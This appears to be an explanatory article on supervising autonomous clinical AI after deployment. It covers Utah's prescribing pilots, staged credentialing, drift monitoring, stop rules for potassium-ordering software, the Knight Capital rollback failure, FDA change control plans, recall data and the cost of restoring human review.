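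A team at Stanford University is building a separate supervisor to watch the agents after deployment. It first picks out unusual cases, then applies fixed rules, and finally sends some cases to a slower auditing agent that explains its judgement of each claim. If each stage receives only the cases flagged by the one before, three stages that each recognise 90% of dangerous recommendations would together catch 73% (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). The first filter may miss a wrong dose that looks ordinary, and the later stages would then never check it.

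ADVOCATE's evidence plan is stronger than Utah's in several ways. Kaiser Permanente will run the agents silently and then in randomised trials, in a system with 21 medical centres and more than 260 clinics. Duke will test them in five health systems and at rural sites, with the two main brands of record system. The Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory will evaluate the results independently. The companies must also apply for FDA authorisation within 24 months of the award.

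That deadline is also a reason for caution, because it is short for a product whose serious errors may be rare. ARPA-H and the FDA both belong to the Department of Health and Human Services, so one department is paying for the product and deciding whether to authorise it. ARPA-H estimates that the agents would save $28 billion a year if they succeed.

### Utah's hospitals as evaluators

Utah's prescribing pilots reach patients through apps, so no hospital committee examines the software first. In October 2026 the state signed contracts with University of Utah Health, Intermountain and several companies to test tools and report back, according to KPCW's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026). Clinicians from both health systems also belong to the state's advisory network, which reviews proposals and helps set standards of evidence. The network only advises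 the Utah Office of AI Policy, which makes the decisions, according to the office's *Clinical AI Advisory Network*.

Health systems could be much better evaluators than a company's own doctors because they hold blood tests, diagnoses and hospital records that an app may lack, but only if they can match each decision to the patient's chart. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy says academic health organisations will review *de-identified* logs, from which names and similar details have been removed. A reviewer with only these logs has roughly the information the software had, and so may miss the same conditions, such as kidney disease. The state could have a health system link the logs to patients' charts internally and publish only the totals.

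Nolla's acne pilot needs this kind of check soon. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes three stages. In the first, limited to 100 patients, a doctor approves each prescription. The second covers 500 patients, with prescriptions reviewed daily after they are issued, and the third has weekly reviews of a sample. According to the state's description, the first stage requires two doctors and good results over hundreds of cases. One hundred patients would provide that many cases only if most of them got several prescriptions. Nolla reports that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of its recommendations in real cases, just above the 95% it needs. The other two new pilots, August AI's and Expect Fitness's, hadn't started when the article appeared in October.

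### Credentialing software like a trainee doctor

Medicine already has a way of giving people more autonomy in steps, and some doctors and officials want to use it for AI. Blumenthal and Patel argued in *The Regulation of Clinical Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that regulators might treat generative AI less like a device and more like a clinician, with training, tests and supervised practice. Medical schools and hospitals often judge trainees one task at a time, using levels of supervision that the educator Olle ten Cate developed. The levels correspond quite closely to those for software:

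| What the trainee may do | Nearest equivalent for software |
|---|---|
| Watch | Silent running |
| Act with a supervisor present | Pre-action review |
| Act with a supervisor available, who checks afterwards | Retrospective review |
| Act alone | Sampled review |
| Supervise others | Checking other software, like Stanford's supervisor |

Utah has presented its medical board with four long-term models, one of which is staged. In that model, the FDA would evaluate the software's training, the state would monitor a "digital residency", and the licensing division would enforce standards afterwards. The other three are AI working in partnership with a doctor, a system based on clinical trials, and oversight throughout a product's life. Utah calls all four models hypotheses and asked the board to help evaluate them.

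A residency for software has some advantages over one for people. A hospital can give the software the same difficult case a hundred times, or test it overnight on the records of every patient with kidney failure from the past five years. It can also keep the version unchanged while collecting evidence.

Critics object that the legal foundation is uncertain. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that Utah's pilots raise the question of whether an AI tool can prescribe or only licensed human physicians can. Mello's warning about vendors changing a product after approval applies to licensing too, because a company can replace the model it had licensed and keep the name, while a doctor who passes an examination remains the same person.

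Comparing software to trainees also understates how far its errors can spread. A resident who misunderstands potassium may harm a few patients before a senior doctor notices, but software with the same misunderstanding would repeat the error in every hospital that installed it. Passing an examination is also weaker evidence of competence for software than for a person. Examiners can assume that a person who diagnoses well also knows to ask about pregnancy or to place the order they have just described, but current AI agents often fail at such steps. Software also can't be deterred by the threat of losing a licence, as a doctor can, so any such threat has to deter the company instead.

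*Privileging* is probably a better template than licensing for approving automated systems. A licence lets a doctor practise medicine in general, while a hospital's privileges let that doctor do particular procedures there. The Joint Commission requires hospitals to evaluate a doctor's early work under each new privilege and to keep reviewing performance afterwards. A similar privilege for software would let one version of a model order potassium tablets on one ward for patients with working kidneys, and ordering infusions would require a separate application.

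## Monitoring after release, software updates and rollback

Allowing one version of a model to order potassium on one ward makes sense only while the model, the ward and the patients stay roughly the same. Once doctors stop approving each order, the hospital needs another way to notice changes and a quick way to stop the software.

### Early and late signals

Suppose the potassium software now sends its orders without approval.

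| Signal | What a change could mean | When it appears |
|---|---|---|
| Missing or odd inputs, such as results in new units | A fault in the data feed | Within minutes |
| Orders per patient | Different patients, or a software fault | Within hours |
| Share of cases escalated | Unfamiliar patients, or a trigger that no longer works | Within hours or days |
| Orders that staff cancel or change | Worse orders, or more careful staff | Within hours or days |
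| The next potassium result | Doses that are too high or too low | Within hours |
| Injuries and deaths | Serious harm, though the illness may be the cause | Days to months |

*Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare Administration and Clinical Informatics* recommends a similar list and adds how quickly users respond and whether performance differs between groups of patients.

The first four signals are quick but ambiguous. If escalations fall by half, the patients may have become simpler to treat, or the software may have stopped receiving the kidney results that used to trigger escalation. The number of cancelled orders also becomes harder to interpret after a promotion. A doctor looked at every order before the promotion, but afterwards the count depends on who happens to notice a mistake, so it can fall just because fewer people are looking.

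### Drift

*Dataset shift*, often called *drift*, is a mismatch between the data a model learned from and the data it now receives. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021) lists many causes. For example, a routine update to the record system can change how it defines a variable. A hospital may buy rural clinics and start treating different patients, or a celebrity's diagnosis may bring in people with few symptoms.

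A gradual decline in a model's performance is easy to miss. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* describes a sepsis model that researchers trained on intensive care patients from 2008 to 2010 and tested on patients from 2017 to 2019. For every 100 patients, 11 of whom had sepsis, the model missed one more case and raised seven more false alarms than in the earlier period. Few doctors would notice one extra missed case in a hundred, so someone has to count the model's errors.

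The University of Michigan's hospital made a much faster change in April 2020, when it switched off the alerts from Epic's sepsis model. In a letter, Finlayson and colleagues say the pandemic had changed the hospital's patients and the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis, and that the model was raising spurious alerts. The hospital's AI committee, which one of the letter's authors chairs, took the model out of use.

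Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, add that nurses had complained of too many alerts, and that the hospital paused them three to four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient. They counted the model's alerts at 24 hospitals, including Michigan's:

| Week, counted from each hospital's first COVID-19 case | Patients in hospital | Alerts per day | Share of patients with an alert |
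|---|---|---|---|
| Three weeks before | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
| Week of the first case | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
| Two weeks after | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| Three weeks after | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |

The share rose partly because the number of patients fell. Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so the remaining patients were sicker on average. If the number of alerts had stayed at 953 while the number of patients fell to 6,634, the share would still have risen to 14%. The other seven percentage points came from additional alerts.

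Wong and colleagues didn't test whether the alerts were accurate, so their figures can't show how much of the increase was due to model error. Turning the alerts off was still reasonable, because even correct alerts can overwhelm nurses, and the hospital's response to an alert was designed for bacterial sepsis.

The measure a hospital tracks affects how soon it would notice a problem. Two weeks after the first case, total alerts were only 13% higher than in the week of that case, an increase that a busy week could explain. The share of patients with an alert was already more than 1.5 times its usual level. A rule based on that share might have prompted a decision a few days before the nurses' complaints did, although Michigan's own numbers may have changed differently from the average.

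Michigan could stop the alerts without interrupting treatment because clinicians were still diagnosing and treating sepsis themselves. Stopping software that writes the orders is harder because someone else has to start writing them.

### Writing a stop rule

A *stop rule* specifies in advance what result will halt a system, so nobody has to argue about it during an emergency. *Digital infrastructures and data interoperability in radiology for prevention* recommends that hospitals have such rules and make someone responsible for monitoring. Nolla's return to full review after a severe adverse event is a simple example.

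Here is an invented rule for the potassium software, which sends 100 orders a day:

- **Measure:** the number of patients whose potassium is above 5.5 mmol/L at the first blood test after an order.
- **Threshold:** five patients.
- **Time window:** one calendar day.
- **Who may stop it:** the software's connection to the pharmacy closes automatically at the threshold. Any nurse, pharmacist or doctor on the ward can also close it at any time. Only the responsible clinician and a pharmacist, acting together, can reopen it.
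- **Orders already sent:** nurses hold any doses they haven't given and pause running infusions. A pharmacist reviews those orders, and every patient who received a dose in the past 24 hours has another blood test.

The last item is easy to forget. Closing the connection stops new orders, but it does not stop a potassium infusion that is already running. Doctors also need to take over ordering straight away, because patients with low potassium still need treatment.

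The threshold is a compromise between false alarms and delay. Suppose 1% of orders normally lead to a high result, and a fault raises this to 4%:

| Patients with high results needed to stop the software | Average time between false alarms | Average time to detect the fault |
|---|---|---|
| 3 in a day | 13 days | 1.3 days |
| 4 in a day | 54 days | 1.8 days |
| 5 in a day | 10 months | 2.7 days |
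| 6 in a day | 5 years | 4.7 days |

A threshold of three would stop the software every couple of weeks when nothing was wrong, and staff would soon start reopening the connection without investigating. Five seems about right, but about ten patients would have had high results by the time that threshold detected the fault, so the hospital also needs a rule for single events. One order for an infusion faster than the hospital allows should stop the software.

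A rule like this also depends on nurses doing the blood tests. If a busy ward skips half of them, the number of high results will fall and the software will look safer. The hospital should therefore track how many patients had the test on time, and bring back human approval if too few did.

For a renewal service, a rule triggered by strokes or kidney failure would act far too late. The rule would have to use earlier signals, such as a sudden fall in escalations or several pharmacists questioning the same drug.

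### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

The best-documented failure of a staged update happened at Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of trading in listed US shares. On August 1, 2012, its software made millions of unwanted trades in 45 minutes, and the company eventually lost more than $460 million on them. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, described the failure in its order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

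Knight's order router split each customer's order into smaller ones and sent them to the exchanges. For a new function, Knight reused a *flag*, a marker on an order that determines which code the router runs. The flag had once activated a function called Power Peg, which Knight stopped using in 2003 but left on its servers. In 2005 Knight moved the code that counted completed trades to determine when Power Peg should stop, and didn't retest Power Peg afterward.

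Starting July 27, technicians installed the new code on a few servers at a time, but they missed one of the eight. Nobody checked their work, and Knight had no written procedure that required a check.

An internal system sent Knight staff 97 emails mentioning "Power Peg disabled" before the market opened at 9:30 a.m. on August 1. Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. When trading began, seven servers worked correctly, but the eighth ran Power Peg, which kept sending orders because it received no signal that the customers' orders were complete. The router produced about 4 million trades from 212 customer orders.

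Engineers then tried to fix the problem with a rollback and made it worse. They removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, but incoming orders still carried the flag, which now activated Power Peg on those servers too. Knight had no clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market, so the router stayed connected while staff looked for the cause.

The unwanted shares accumulated in an account with a $2 million limit, but the limit wasn't connected to anything that could block an order. Knight ended up with positions worth about $6.65 billion. If they had built up at a steady rate, roughly $2.5 million per second, they would have passed the limit in about a second. Senior staff saw the account growing on a monitoring screen that showed no limits, raised no automatic alerts and lagged when trading was heavy.

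The SEC's market access rule already required brokers to have automatic controls that block orders before they reach the market if they would take the firm past a preset financial limit, exceed sensible prices or sizes, or look like duplicates. Knight had some checks earlier in the process, but they couldn't catch a fault in the router, the last step. The company agreed to pay $12 million in the first case under the rule, according to the SEC (2013).

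A hospital can put similar limits between its ordering software and the pharmacy. A separate program could cap the potassium that one patient receives in a day, refuse a second order until a new blood result arrives, and close the connection if the software sends more than a set number of orders in an hour. These limits would catch a fault like Knight's in seconds, which no person watching a screen could do reliably, but they would miss a wrong dose that looks normal.

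Staging the update didn't protect Knight, because nobody confirmed that each stage had worked. Rolling back to the old version was also unsafe, since the incoming orders had changed. A hospital should therefore test the rollback as carefully as the update and, if it doesn't know what is wrong, close the connection before rolling back.

Knight had also had a warning in October 2011, when it lost nearly $7.5 million after one of its trading desks used leftover test data in live trading. It fixed that system but didn't ask whether other systems could send wrong orders for other reasons.

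### Updates approved in advance

An update can invalidate the evidence for promoting a system, because doctors reviewed only the old version's orders. But requiring a full regulatory review of every update would discourage companies from fixing known faults.

The FDA's compromise is the *predetermined change control plan*, with which it approves a set of future changes when it authorises the device. The current guidance, the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), recommends three parts. The FDA's 2024 version of the guidance, which the current one replaced, explains them in detail:

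1. The *description of modifications* lists the specific changes the company intends to make.
2. The *modification protocol* sets out the data, retraining methods, tests and pass marks for each change, and how the company will release it and tell users.
3. The *impact assessment* weighs the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the tests control the risks.

If a change is in the plan and passes its tests, the company can release it without a new application. If it fails and the company can't resolve the failure, the company must record the result and leave the change out.

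Companies should compare each new version with both the original device and the previous version. The comparison with the original prevents a slow decline. If each update were allowed to be two percentage points worse than the one before, five updates could lower performance by ten points without any of them failing the comparison with the previous version.

The plan mostly covers changes that improve performance at the same task, add new sources of the same kind of data, or tune the device for a group of patients within its authorised use. In one of the FDA's hypothetical examples, software sounds an alarm when an intensive care patient becomes unstable. The company may retrain it to raise fewer false alarms, as the plan specifies. If the retrained model can also predict instability in advance, the company needs a new application before it can advertise this. In another, software helps clinicians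 assess skin lesions. The company may extend it to new smartphones, but needs a new application to offer a version for patients.

Following the protocol matters as much as listing the change. In one example, a company retrains its ventilator software as planned but has to use a different standard for the right answer, so it also needs a new application.

*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes an update made under such a plan to Fibresolve, software that helps diagnose a lung-scarring disease. The new version had to meet the original targets for sensitivity and specificity on data from patients who weren't in its training data. It also had to do no worse than the previous version in subgroups. These plans are still uncommon. According to *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*, 28 of 168 AI devices that the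 FDA authorised in 2024 (16.7%) had one.

The approach suits a model that does one measurable task. It is harder to apply to software built on a general language model, because replacing that model can change every answer at once in ways the company may not know in advance. The approach also covers only devices that go through FDA authorisation, which Doctronic's software has not done. On rollback, the 2024 guidance only includes a question about whether the company will have criteria or a plan for returning to an earlier version.

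### Changes that should bring back approval

Sending a system back to pre-action review after every update would be wasteful. A sensible test is whether the change could produce an order that nobody has reviewed the like of before. For the potassium software, that might work as follows:

| Change | Supervision afterwards |
|---|---|
| Clearer wording in the log | As before |
| A lower maximum dose | As before, while watching for undertreated patients |
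| A looser escalation trigger | Pre-action review of cases the old trigger would have escalated |
| Permission to order infusions as well as tablets | Silent running, then pre-action review, for infusions only |
| An update to the hospital's record system | Pre-action review until staff confirm that the inputs are still correct |
| A new underlying model | Silent running, then pre-action review of everything |

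A hospital is most likely to overlook the record-system update, because the ordering software itself hasn't changed. Finlayson and colleagues recommend that the IT department flag any change that affects the data a model receives.

Running the old and new versions on the same past cases can save a lot of review. If they give the same order in 9,800 of 10,000 cases, any difference in their error rates on these cases must come from the other 200, so experts need to judge only those. With a language model, the team should run each version several times. The comparison can't reveal mistakes that both versions make.

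Frequent updates make promotion harder to justify. If every new model needed 250 reviewed renewals in each of Doctronic's nine drug classes, a service with 1,000 renewals a month would take more than two months to collect them. A company that replaced its model every month could therefore never promote the whole formulary. That seems fair, and it would give companies a reason to keep using a stable version.

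### How well anyone is watching

Many hospitals do little monitoring after release. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* cites a national sample in which 58.1% of US hospitals monitored AI after implementation in 2024, but most of the hospitals that did so had no continuous check for drift. In interviews for *Managing a “responsibility vacuum” in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare*, most institutions used improvised methods, and one senior doctor said that about five years earlier "we weren't monitoring anything". *State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) reports that even the Mayo Clinic, which has released 17 of its own radiology algorithms since 2019, has only recently increased its monitoring.

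Regulators rely heavily on reports of problems. In *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025) examined the FDA's database of such reports from 2010 to 2023. They found 943 reports for 823 AI devices, and fewer than five devices accounted for over 98% of the reports. The makers of those devices may have been more careful about reporting, so the counts don't show that their devices were the most dangerous.

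The reports were also of poor quality. None gave the location of the event, and 73% didn't show whether a health professional had made the report. Both events classed as deaths were apparently unrelated to the device.

More basically, the database collects individual events, while drift shows up only across many patients. If software gives a healthy patient an 80% chance of disease, it may be working correctly, because one in five patients given that estimate should be healthy. If it gives 100 patients an 80% chance and only 30 are ill, something is wrong, but no single case would prompt a report. Babic and colleagues suggest that companies send the FDA quarterly updates on changes in their training data and in how hospitals use the device.

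Recalls, in which a company corrects a device or takes it back, are a clear sign of trouble. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) found 182 recalls affecting 60 of 950 AI devices. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly double the rate for all devices that went through the same FDA process, so the first year is a bad time to relax monitoring.

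Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, checked 903 devices against reports of problems in the United States and safety notices in 18 European countries. Companies had recalled 43 of the devices, typically after about 15 months, and 22 of those had no matching report or notice. Differences in names may have hidden some matches, but a hospital can't treat an absence of reports as evidence that a device is safe.

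Both studies linked recalls to a lack of clinical testing. Ren and colleagues found that companies had recalled 7.8% of devices without a clinical study and 2.6% of devices with one. Much of that gap may have other causes. When they used a statistical model to estimate the one-year risk for a typical device with no reported problems, they got 4.9% without a study and 3.7% with one, with large uncertainty. Lee and colleagues found a stronger link. After their own adjustments, devices without reported validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall. The two studies cover many of the same devices, so they don't independently confirm each other.

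Most of these devices analyse medical images and few send orders, so their recall rates are a weak guide to how often prescribing software would fail.

### Bringing human review back

Rollback is easy in the first month after a promotion, when the reviewers are still there and remember how to do the job. It becomes harder as the organisation adapts to working without them.

Suppose a service renews 10,000 prescriptions a month, and doctors review 10% of them at three minutes each, which takes 50 hours. If a fault forces the service back to pre-action review, doctors must check every renewal before it is issued, which takes 500 hours. Without more doctors, the service can either let a queue build up until patients run out of their drugs or cut each review to 18 seconds. The records would still show that a doctor reviewed every renewal, but reviews that short would catch very little.

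Hiring more doctors takes time, and those already on staff may be out of practice, as endoscopists were after working with AI. Removing people from the process also leaves less evidence about how well the software works. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*, a British article, notes that once radiologists stop reading the X-rays, a hospital can't compare their reports with the software's. It suggests having radiologists read a random sample of the images the software called normal.

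Regularly reviewing a sample of cases would also keep some people in practice, especially if they decide each case before seeing the software's answer. A hospital could even switch the software off for one planned shift a month. Staff would do the work themselves, and managers would learn how long it takes and which of them can no longer do it.

The service could also limit its volume to what its reserve of reviewers can handle. With 200 hours of review a month available at short notice, it could return 4,000 renewals to full review at three minutes each. It could then bring back approval for anticoagulants and other risky drugs first, and pause or refer elsewhere any renewals it can neither review properly nor trust the software to handle. Keeping doctors in reserve reduces the savings from automation, so a company should include that cost when it proposes to remove the approval step.
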